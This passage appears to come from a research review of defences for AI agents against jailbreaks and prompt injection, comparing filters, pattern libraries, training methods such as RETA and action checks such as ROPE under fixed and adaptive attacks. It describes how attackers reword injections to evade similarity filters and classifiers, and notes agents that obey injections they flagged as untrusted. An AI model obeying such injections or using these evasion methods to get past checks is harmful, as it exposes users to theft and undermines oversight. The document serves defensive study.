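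*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of an attack library. The system it describes protects a chat model with three checks. The first compares each prompt with about 2,400 recorded jailbreaks and computes a score from the three closest. If that score is too low to flag the prompt, the second check uses a language model to compare the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. The third examines the chat model's response.

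GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of jailbreaks before they reached ChatGLM3-6B, the small chat model used in most of the tests. It detected every prompt built from two well-known role-play templates, but its library of known attacks draws on the collection those templates come from. Against PAIR's automatically rewritten requests, all three checks together detected 75.6%, even though the library also contained PAIR prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to PAIR's rewriting, which produces more varied prompts than templates do, since templated prompts have much the same meaning.

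When the third check catches an attack that got past the first two, the system adds the prompt to the library. When the library started empty, average detection on incoming prompts rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 hostile prompts. This is the best evidence for the claim that attackers reuse ideas, at least among attacks from a fixed set of methods.

For the adaptive test, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds per prompt. After each round they measured the prompt's similarity to the library, and they stopped once the similarity fell below the threshold.

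| Share of the 1,440 prompts that | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| passed the library | at least 6.9% | 16.1% |
| also passed the strategy check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| made the chat model comply | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The first figure for the original wording follows from the second, because a prompt must pass the library before it can pass the strategy check.

About 84% of the prompts stayed above the library's detection threshold even after 20 rounds of changes aimed directly at lowering their similarity scores. Swapping in synonyms evidently doesn't move a long jailbreak prompt far in the embedding space.

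In the last row, the attack that adapts to the defence does worse than the one that ignores it, which is odd. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving a prompt away from known jailbreaks may also remove the features that made it work. This has some support, since among prompts that passed both checks, about 70% of the originals succeeded, compared with 20 of the 48 paraphrases (42%). But their suggestion doesn't explain why the strategy check caught more of the paraphrased prompts. Perhaps repeated substitutions made the text sound unnatural or the disguise more obvious.

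The 1.4% result is for a fairly weak attacker. A real attacker could keep the original prompts that already worked and paraphrase only the others, which would give at least the original 4.9%. The paraphrasing in this test also targeted only the similarity score, ignoring the strategy check and whether the chat model still complied. It replaced words with synonyms but didn't change the structure or the cover story.

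A library of known attacks can also cause false alarms if it contains mislabelled prompts. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In one case, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored "jailbreak" that asks for an itinerary with a budget, travel gear advice and safety precautions. Nothing in the published part of that entry looks hostile. The system builds its library automatically and judges datasets' quality by likes and downloads, so it seems to have imported some harmless prompts under the wrong label. Every such entry will match harmless requests on the same topic.

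None of these tests used an agent that calls tools. The chat model, which Chang and colleagues chose for its weak safety training, received a single hostile prompt from its user. A long jailbreak prompt also contains much more text to match against the library than one hostile sentence in an email would. If the software embeds the whole email, the vector will mostly reflect the harmless text around that sentence.

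Checking tool results would also add delay and false alarms. GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds to check an input, mostly waiting for calls to a language model. Checking 20 tool results in a task would therefore add more than two minutes. If the 1.6% false-alarm rate carried over to tool results and the errors were independent, about 28% of such tasks would trigger an alarm without any attack.

### Storing the pattern instead of the text

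If two attacks share an idea but not a topic, a library of ideas might match them better than a library of texts. Xiang, Zhang and Chen (2025) built such a library for ALRPHFS, their defence system for agents. They started from R-Judge, a collection of 569 recorded agent interactions labelled safe or unsafe, and had a language model summarise what went wrong in each unsafe one.

In one recording, a user asks an agent to read an email about a research project. The email contains a request to give a friend permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent grants it. The stored pattern is that the agent follows a third party's injected instruction to perform unauthorised access. It leaves out the lock, the friend and the email address, so in principle it also covers an injected payment.

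Xiang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates by grouping similar patterns and keeping representative ones. Next, GPT-4o wrote new variants of the attacks, including reworded ones, and the researchers used those that escaped detection to revise the library. They also used safe recordings that looked dangerous. In one, the agent received an injected request for passwords and reported it to the user without obeying. The library flagged this as an attack, so they revised the pattern to cover carrying out such a request but not reporting it.

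While the agent runs, a language model turns each user request and each planned action into the same kind of abstract description. The software scores it against every stored pattern:

$$s = \alpha\, s_{\text{words}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{cos}}$$

where $s_{\text{words}}$ measures shared keywords, $s_{\text{cos}}$ is the cosine similarity and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A score above the threshold blocks the request or action at once. A lower score sends it to a slower step, in which a language model reads the closest patterns and reasons about the risk.

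On Agent Security Bench, ALRPHFS with GPT-4o-mini as its language model judged 83.1% of cases correctly, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o-mini without the library. The scores for each type of attack differ in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases per type, so only the larger differences are informative. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' criticism of how this benchmark counts successful attacks also applies here.

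On TrustAgent, a set of tasks in which agents can cause harm without any attacker, ALRPHFS missed 28.6% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the safe ones. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it missed 21.8% and wrongly flagged 21.7%, and stopping at about one safe action in five would make an agent hard to use.

Most of the protection came from the slower reasoning. Without it, the share of harmful TrustAgent cases that got through rose from 21.8% to 52.1%, and accuracy on Agent Security Bench fell from 79.4% to 39.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 58.8% on that benchmark with no library, so similarity matching alone did worse than asking a model. In two published examples, harmful actions had similarity scores of only 0.61 and 0.62 with their closest patterns, and the language model had to make the final judgement.

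Reading the library still helped that model. Accuracy fell to 63.8% when Xiang and colleagues left out the rounds of attack and revision. But this makes ALRPHFS more a language-model judge with good examples than a paraphrase detector. Abstraction doesn't always help either. In GuardrailAgent, summaries of attack strategies worked well for most attacks, but stored prompts were more useful against PAIR, the attack that relies most on rewriting.

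### Matching a request to a known legitimate one

The software can instead check whether an input means the same as one of the legitimate requests the agent is supposed to handle. If an input is unfamiliar, the software then holds it back or has the agent ask the user what she meant, whereas the same input would pass a comparison with known attacks.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this kind of matching as a way to improve reliability, with no attacker involved. Their agents carried out a project, such as a procurement plan, one step at a time as the user requested. A separate module recorded which steps were finished, blocked or cancelled. For each request, a matcher decided which step the user meant, using a language-model call rather than an embedding comparison. The module then told the agent whether to carry out that step,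 and in a stricter version it also refused any action that broke the rules.

The matcher agreed with the script on every request that used the study's standard phrasings. Zhang and colleagues then had a different model reword the requests. The table shows the share of 64 projects in which the agent made no mistakes.

| What the agent received | Standard phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
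| An accurate checklist as well | 62% | 61% |
| Instructions from the module | 92% | 58% |
| Instructions, with violations refused | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still identified about 97.6% of the reworded requests correctly. But each project had 19 such requests, and one wrong match could ruin the project. If errors were independent, 37% of projects would contain at least one wrong match.

Nearly all the errors occurred when the user asked for "the major equipment acquisition" instead of "the main equipment order". The matcher chose a neighbouring step that also involved equipment. The module then reported that the step was finished or blocked, and the agent acted on that report. Agents that saw only the conversation interpreted the same phrase correctly, so in this case the input check was worse at handling the paraphrase than the agent it was checking.

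The stricter module still did much better than no module (78% against 50%). Zhang and colleagues recommend that such a module show the user which step it has selected, and prompt the user when it finds no match.

### Where agents have a reference text

Paraphrase detection needs something to compare the input with, and agents differ in whether they have it. A robot with a fixed set of commands has the clearest reference. Suppose a matcher replaced each paraphrase with the closest original instruction before it reached OpenVLA, and was right 95% of the time. With the success rates that Li and colleagues measured for original instructions (85.6%) and for another task's instruction (2.4%), the expected success rate would be

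$$0.95 \times 85.6\% + 0.05 \times 2.4\% \approx 81.4\%$$

The matcher would need to be right only about 54% of the time to beat the unaided robot's 47.6% on paraphrases. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but BINDIntent, which replaces unfamiliar object names with known ones, gives some reason to expect the matcher to work.

Substituting the stored command also limits what an attacker can do by rewording. Any clauses he adds disappear, and he can at most trigger a different permitted command. That could still do harm if "turn on the stove" and "turn off the stove" are both on the list. The robot would also need a threshold for rejecting requests that match no stored command, or it would carry out the nearest one whenever a user asked for something new.

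An office assistant can't list every legitimate request in advance, but it can compare an input with the user's current task. *PromptSleuth* (2025) has a language model identify the tasks in an input and how they relate to the user's, because injected tasks are often unrelated. This should catch a request to forward passwords when the user asked to pay an electricity bill. It is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, as with AgentDojo's London and Paris hotels. Like the removal methods, it would probably miss a false account number in the bill.

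The stored task is less useful against tampering with the user's own instruction. If the software holds a trustworthy copy of what the user typed, it can check whether the instruction matches that copy exactly, so it doesn't need a similarity score. If it holds only the altered version, it has nothing to compare that version with.

The remaining option is a log of past attacks, which suits a company that runs many agents and sees the same campaigns repeatedly. The company would have to record the injected sentence separately from the email around it, and remove harmless entries before they cause false alarms. How much protection this would give is unknown, as there seems to be no published test that puts a paraphrase detector in front of a running, tool-using agent, rewords known injections, and measures how many attacks succeed and how many tasks fail.

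## How the defences hold up when the attacker adapts

Most of the low attack success rates published for these defences were measured using attacks that predate the defence. A real attacker can email an agent instructions to make a payment, see whether the money arrives, and try another wording if it doesn't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

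Testing a defence against fixed attacks is still informative, because someone who sends the same email to thousands of strangers may never tailor it to any of them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and the dispute is over how well defences work when the attacker adapts.

### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive test shows how well a particular set of attacks did. If researchers try a set $A$ and report the best result, then

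$$\max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } a} \text{ASR}(a)$$

A high attack success rate shows that a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the attacks were weak. Yin and colleagues found in September 2026 that a newly trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 models against which attackers trained by earlier methods had a 0% success rate. People also find attacks that programs miss. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, automated search succeeded in 69%. Participants in a public competition succeeded in all of them, though many people were trying at once.

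To interpret a low attack success rate, a reader needs to know how much the attacker knew about the defence, what it saw after each attempt and how many attempts it had.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so that test results reflect the defence's strength and not the attacker's ignorance. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's task and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the document. Nasr and colleagues' search program got past MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence works, and 95% of the time with one.

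More feedback doesn't always help the attacker. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker normally learns only how many times an injection worked. With this feedback, it achieved a 28.0% success rate against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard. When Ma and colleagues also revealed the filter's scores and the reason for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on passing the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. In travel tasks, telling the attacker which user requests an injection had worked on raised the rate from 8.6% to 15.7%.

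In the same setting, the rate rose modestly with more rounds of rewriting, from 26.0% after two to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Other studies allow far more attempts. Four of the attacks that He and colleagues used could run the defended agent between 80 and 260 times per case. Nasr and colleagues set no artificial limit, because they don't consider a defence secure if a day of computing on a GPU cluster can break it.

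### Ten defences against rewritten injections

AutoDojo is a program that adapts injections to whatever agent and defence it faces. Its attacker controls one text that the agent will read, such as a bill, but doesn't know which defence is installed or what the user will ask for. One injection $x$ therefore has to work for many requests, and its score is the number of cases in which it does:

$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's task in case } c]$$

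The program first scores some known attacks. In each of six rounds, a language model (Gemini-3.1-Pro) reads the best attempts so far, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes one new injection, which the program scores. The program then returns the best injection written during these rounds, even if a known attack did better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to isolate the effect of rewriting, but a real attacker would use whatever worked, so the higher of the two attack success rates is the fairer estimate for each defence.

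The main tests cover 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace environment because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in over half of its cases. The table shows two of the five models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: clean utility | Fixed ASR | Adapted ASR | Gemini-2.5-Flash: clean utility | Fixed ASR | Adapted ASR |
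|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 63.2% | 45.0% | 29.6% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 41.9% | 30.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
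| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 59.6% | 14.4% | 26.5% |

DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool's result and removes injected instructions. The study's other four defences, including ROPE, restrict what the agent may do instead of inspecting text. They kept the success rate of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini at 7.7% or less.

Each figure comes from a single run, and clean utility was measured on only 57 tasks, so one task changes it by 1.8 points. The increase in successful attacks against PIGuard, from none to about 109 in 389, is far too large to be due to chance.

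PromptGuard had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. The agent completed two fewer clean tasks, and both attack success rates fell by three to four points. Meta's own test had more favourable results, but it counted an attack as stopped if PromptGuard flagged any part of the recording. Ma and colleagues had each classifier score a tool result sentence by sentence and deleted only the flagged sentences, so a partly detected injection could still work.

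PIGuard lowered ASR much more, and its cost varied greatly between environments. The table shows its effect on GPT-4o-mini.

| Environment | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, PIGuard | Adapted ASR, no defence | Adapted ASR, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.3% | 56.3% | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 76.2% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 15.2% |
| Travel | 65.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 8.6% |

In the banking environment, PIGuard did not impair the agent's work but barely hindered the adapted attack. It stopped most adapted attacks only in environments where it also deleted much of what the agent needed.

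He and colleagues found that PIGuard reduced clean utility much less on AgentDojo, with a 2-point gain on Qwen3-4B and a 3-point loss on Llama-3.1-8B. They classified each tool result as a whole. Scoring every sentence separately gives the classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different models and tasks. A company that installs PIGuard can't assume either result will hold in its own setup without testing it.

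Some recent models resist injections so well that a filter adds little protection. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 0.3% of fixed injections and 1.8% of adapted ones. PIGuard lowered the rate for adapted injections to 0.8%, but the agent then completed about a third fewer clean tasks. Results on fixed attacks can still understate the risk from adapted ones. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, adapted injections succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place, more often than fixed injections did with no filter.

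The pattern was similar on AgentDyn, which added 560 attack cases. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard's ASR rose from 6.6% to 14.8% when the attacker adapted, and clean utility was 25.0%, compared with 46.7% without a defence. With ProtectAI, the agent completed only 1.7% of clean tasks.

A developer could retrain a filter on the injections that AutoDojo writes. Ma and colleagues consider this worthwhile but argue that the attacker can always respond by running AutoDojo again on the retrained filter. They didn't test repeated rounds of retraining and attack, so they haven't shown how many it would take to make further attacks too expensive.

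### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each one relies on outside content. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as the new address to put on an account. Other requests name the action but leave the details to a document, as in "pay the bill that came this week". The most open requests leave the action itself to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

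The more open the request, the more often adapted injections succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Action left open (24 cases) | Details left open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PromptGuard | 75.0% | 56.7% | 30.7% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |

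Ma and colleagues explain that when the user lets a document determine the agent's action, an injection no longer has to look like an instruction. A filter trained to detect instructions will miss an injection that doesn't look like one. CounterSteer had the same weakness on gpt-oss-20b.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The 24 cases in the most open group come from only four user tasks, none of them travel tasks. Most of the fully specified cases (91 of 127) are travel tasks, which were the hardest to attack anyway. In banking, the only environment with all three kinds of request, adapted injections against undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the most open cases, 23.2% of the intermediate cases and 13.9% of the fully specified cases, but the first figure is based on only nine cases, six of which succeeded.

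The pattern is less clear in AgentDyn, which has 114 cases in the most open group. With no defence, adapted injections succeeded against Gemini-2.5-Flash in 52.6% of cases where the user left the action open, 65.5% where only the details were open and 23.6% where the request was complete. In the benchmark's daily-life tasks, the kind of request made no clear difference. Fully specified requests seem safer in general, but there is only weak evidence that leaving the action open is riskier than leaving only the details open.

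This comparison doesn't quite support advising users to spell out what they want, because the groups it compares contain different tasks. A direct test would give an agent the same task in both vague and precise wording. Requiring precise wording also defeats part of the purpose of an assistant, since a user who has to look up the amount and the account number has already done most of the work of paying the bill.

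### Two explanations for the collapse

He and colleagues compared four kinds of defence. Spotlighting and sandwiching change the prompt, PromptGuard and PIGuard filter the input, and Meta-SecAlign retrains the model. MELON and DataSentinel rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word.

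The table gives their results on Qwen3-4B, along with those of RETA, the defence they propose. The figures for fixed attacks are averages over five attacks on 420 cases, and those for adaptive attacks are averages over six attacks on 40 cases.

| Defence | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR | Utility under adaptive attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 62.1% | 57.7% |
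| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 66.3% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

The two ASR columns cover different cases, so it is fairest to compare defences within the adaptive column. There, the agent obeyed about as many injections with the PIGuard filter as without it. Meta-SecAlign still stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on the undefended model.

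These adaptive attacks were not especially strong. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because at least one simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model, yet the best adaptive attack succeeded on that model in only 57.5% of them. An attacker who reused the right fixed attack for each case should have succeeded nearly every time, so even the adaptive column may understate the danger.

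Their first explanation is that defences check the incoming text when they should check the agent's next action. A defence computes features $\phi(o)$ of a tool result $o$ and uses them to decide whether to block it. The attacker controls $o$, so it can search for a version that keeps the hostile goal but has features the defence accepts. The attacker cannot change the user's task, so the task is a better reference point.

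An experiment with two trained versions of Qwen3-4B supports this. Both learned from attacked examples, but one also learned to reason about whether its next action served the user's task. That version followed 4.2% of unfamiliar fixed injections, while the other followed 19.6%. Under the strongest adaptive attack, the rates were 27.5% and 40.0%, a difference of only five cases in 40.

Access to the user's task is not enough, however. DataFilter also reads the task, but AutoDojo's injections still succeeded against it in a third of cases on GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter still has to decide which parts of the text to remove. An agent that checks its own next action has a more direct decision to make, but it makes that decision after reading the hostile text.

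The second explanation is that the attacks developers train on are too similar. A program that learns to write successful injections tends to find one approach that works and keep producing variants of it, so the defended model learns to resist that approach and little else. He et al. added such injections to a model's training data and found that they were concentrated on two templates. The trained model then obeyed one unfamiliar family of attacks 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

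That family was not typical. Training on the same narrow set of attacks worked less well than it could have, but it still reduced average ASR across all the unfamiliar families from 33.3% to 19.6%, and ASR for the strongest adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

### Training against varied attacks

RETA (reasoning-enabled task alignment) addresses both problems by training the agent with rewards for what it does and how it reasons. It does not control where the agent's representations lie.

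The developers first train an attacking model on the undefended agent. It earns one reward when an injection succeeds and another when the injection uses an unfamiliar strategy. To measure unfamiliarity, a language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector. The program then looks for 32 basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the vectors seen so far:

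$$\min_{V,A}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - VA\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert A\rVert_{1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the recorded strategies, the columns of $V$ are the basic strategies, and $A$ holds the weights that combine the basic strategies into the recorded ones. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so each recorded strategy is a mixture of only a few basic ones.

For a new injection, another language model gives a score $E$ from 1 to 5 for how well the existing basic strategies explain it. The reward for variety is

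$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{E-1}{4}$$

An injection with a score of 5 is fully explained and receives no reward, while one with a score of 2 receives 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the list to include successful strategies that the list had explained poorly, so repeating them no longer brings a reward.

The agent then trains on the successful injections. It earns separate rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for its reasoning before each tool call. A judge model checks whether this reasoning identifies any text meant to divert the agent, and whether it justifies the next call solely by the user's task.

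Over the six adaptive attacks, RETA's average ASR was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B (7 successes in 240 attempts) and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B (9 in 240). No single attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attacks succeeded 30 times on Qwen3-4B and 12 times on Llama-3.1-8B. RETA was clearly more secure on Qwen3-4B, but the difference on Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance. On Qwen3-4B, however, RETA completed fewer of the users' tasks than Meta-SecAlign, by 13 points under adaptive attack and 4 points on clean inputs.

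He et al. trained RETA on AgentDyn and tested it on AgentDojo, so its results don't simply reflect memorised tasks. Each part of the training seems to help. Under the strongest adaptive attack, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B was 50.0% after training on fixed attacks alone, 17.5% after training on generated ones and 7.5% with the full method. The contribution of the reward for variety is less clear. In a separate comparison, models trained on the attacker's latest output followed 20% of an unfamiliar set of injections by the end of the run with that reward, and 25% without it.

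RETA also has a characteristic failure, in which the agent correctly describes an instruction as untrusted and then follows it anyway. The training scores the final outcome and the reasoning separately, so nothing directly rewards the agent for acting on its own conclusion. The agent also sometimes makes the opposite error and rejects information it needs because the information came from a tool.

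That error is hard to avoid if every action has to follow from the user's task alone, because a request to pay a bill doesn't contain the account number. He et al. don't report separate results for injections that change only a value like the account number.

The reasoning takes time as well. On clean tasks, Qwen3-4B took two to three times as long with RETA as without it.

### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

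The next table collects the adaptive tests on agents that read tool results. The GPT-4o-mini figures come from Ma and colleagues, the Qwen3-4B figures from He and colleagues, and the large-budget figures from the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues. In the last column, the Llama-3.1-8B figures come from He and colleagues and the Gemini-2.5-Flash figures from Ma and colleagues, while those for CounterSteer, CommandSans and the Sanitizer come from the studies that introduced them. "Untested" means that none of these studies reports such a test, though someone may have run one elsewhere.

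| Family | Defence | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Six attacks, Qwen3-4B | Large-budget attack | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | ACT; robots trained on paraphrases | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Representation redirecting | CounterSteer | Untested | Untested | Untested | 17.5% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Representation redirecting | Circuit breakers; DRIP; ALICE | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
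| Training on outputs | Meta-SecAlign | Untested | 12.5% | 96% | 5.0% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Training on outputs | RETA | Untested | 2.9% | Untested | 3.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Input filtering | PromptGuard | 49.4% | 27.9% | Over 90% | 13.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Input filtering | PIGuard | 28.0% | 33.8% | 71% | 18.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Input filtering | ProtectAI | 15.4% | Untested | Over 90% | 6.4% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
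| Sanitisation | Spotlighting | 46.8% | 28.3% | Over 95% | 12.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Sanitisation | DataFilter | 33.4% | Untested | Untested | 26.5% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| Sanitisation | CommandSans | Untested | Untested | Untested | 2.8% (email assistant, human attackers) |
| Sanitisation | Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer | Untested | Untested | Untested | 30% (Slack tasks) |
| Sanitisation | Defensive paraphrasing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
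| Paraphrase detection | GuardrailAgent; ALRPHFS | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The choice of attacker and model often matters more than the choice of defence. Meta-SecAlign's ASR ranges from 5% to 96%. The strongest attack used by He and colleagues, a genetic search with settings taken from Nasr and colleagues, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in only 25% of cases on Qwen3-4B. The two studies don't share enough details to show whether the model, the cases or the quality of the search explains the difference. RETA's low figures come from the weaker of these attackers, so comparing them with the large-budget column would unfairly favour RETA over every other defence.

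Several of the methods have been tested against adaptive attackers only outside an agent. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers on every request in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for chat models. ACT held up well against adaptive harmful requests on most models but poorly against adaptive injections in single-turn tasks. GuardrailAgent has been tested only against an attacker that swapped synonyms. These results do not transfer directly to agents, where the attacker controls one passage among many and a tool call does the damage.

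All the agent tests in the table concern injections. Wu and colleagues used SABER's attacker to alter user instructions, but only on robots without a defence. An obvious next experiment would be to train the attacker against the version of OpenVLA trained on paraphrases.

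## The objection that checks belong on actions, not on text

A stranger who emails a woman's assistant can steal her money only if the assistant calls the payment tool with his account number. Critics of representation alignment, input filtering and paraphrase detection conclude that software outside the model should check that call, however the email is worded.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call such defences "out-of-band" because the check sits outside the stream of text that the attacker can write to. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at recognising hostile input. Natural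 language has no grammar that would allow the same fix, so on this view the separation between commands and untrusted text has to happen outside the model.

The objection is stronger when attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where adaptive injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred.

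### The inseparability argument

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar claimed on theoretical grounds that no amount of training can close this gap (*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*). Their argument has three premises. First, a model uses the same embedding function to turn trusted instructions and untrusted text into vectors, so the word "pay" starts out as the same vector in both. Second, the untrusted text feeds into the computation that chooses the next action, since otherwise the model couldn't use it. Third, the same meaning can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them.

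The property they want is that rewording untrusted text should never change a decision about refusing, calling a tool or writing to memory:

$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

Here $s$ is the trusted instruction, $u$ and $u'$ are two versions of the untrusted text with the same meaning, and $C$ is the model's decision. Under the theorem, no method that works only inside such a model can guarantee this for every input.

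Part of the proof concerns telling trusted from untrusted text by its representation. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

$$P_{\text{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions of representations are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The overlap is certain for single words, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. For later layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume it. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a different distance, which can be small even when two distributions don't overlap at all.

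The last step of the proof also doesn't follow. Correct behaviour on a finite set of wordings can't certify correct behaviour on the rest, but that doesn't mean the model fails on some of them, because it might generalise correctly. A useless model that refused everything would satisfy the property, as would a dangerous one that obeyed every injection in any wording.

The argument therefore rules out a guarantee based on training alone, but representation training such as ACT or CounterSteer can still stop most attacks. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that some defences may work better than others in practice.

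The theorem does not apply to systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls. Pant and colleagues also accept ASIDE, which gives instruction and data tokens different embeddings, as an early example of the separation they want. This seems too generous, because a model can identify a sentence as data and still follow it, as RETA's agents sometimes did.

### How ROPE checks a payment

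*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an action check that examines where the value in a tool call came from. Largely the same team built AutoDojo.

Before any task begins, a language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools. It lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the parameters through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each parameter gets a default rule for where its value may come from. Some rules accept only values that appear in the user's request, while others also accept values from a source the user named or from the user's own records. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository, the default rule accepts no value. The developers review this list and then leave it fixed.

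When a request arrives, a second language-model call, the router, identifies the sources the user named and adjusts any rule that doesn't fit the task. It receives only the request, the list of parameters and trusted facts about the account, such as the user's contacts. The router sets the policy before the agent opens any third-party text, so rewording that text cannot change the policy.

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to pay the bill emailed from her power company's billing address. The router records that address as a named source. The agent then works as usual, with no limits on what it reads, while ordinary code labels each piece of text with its origin. A stranger who signs his email with the power company's name still can't send it from the company's verified address. Files and web pages without a verified author count as untrusted, even if the user mentioned them.

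When the agent calls the payment tool, the code allows the call only if

$$x_p \in \mathrm{Adm}_t\big(\pi_r(f,p)\big) \quad \text{for every sensitive parameter } p \text{ of tool } f$$

where $x_p$ is the proposed value, $\pi_r(f,p)$ is the rule for request $r$, and $\mathrm{Adm}_t$ is the set of values that this rule accepts at step $t$. For rules about sources, the value must appear whole in an accepted text, so a trusted mention of "notevil.com" doesn't admit "evil.com". The account number in the power company's email passes. The stranger's number fails, although it has the right format and would probably have survived every cleaning method.

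Ma and colleagues prove that a parameter with a source rule only receives values that appear in an accepted source, and that rewording untrusted text never changes the decision on a given value. The proofs assume that the platform's labels are accurate, that the user's records initially contain no attacker's values, and that the list of sensitive parameters is complete. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts.

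### ROPE and eleven other defences

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini under the standard fixed attack, averaged over three AgentDojo environments (banking, Slack and travel) and three AgentDyn ones. Progent uses a language model to write rules about which tool calls to allow. DRIFT predicts a plan from the request and uses a language model to judge departures from that plan. PFI hides untrusted content from the model that plans the task. Tool Filter limits which tools the agent can use.

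| Defence | AgentDojo: clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR | AgentDyn: clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 43.2% | 59.6% | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
| Sandwiching | 59.4% | 46.7% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
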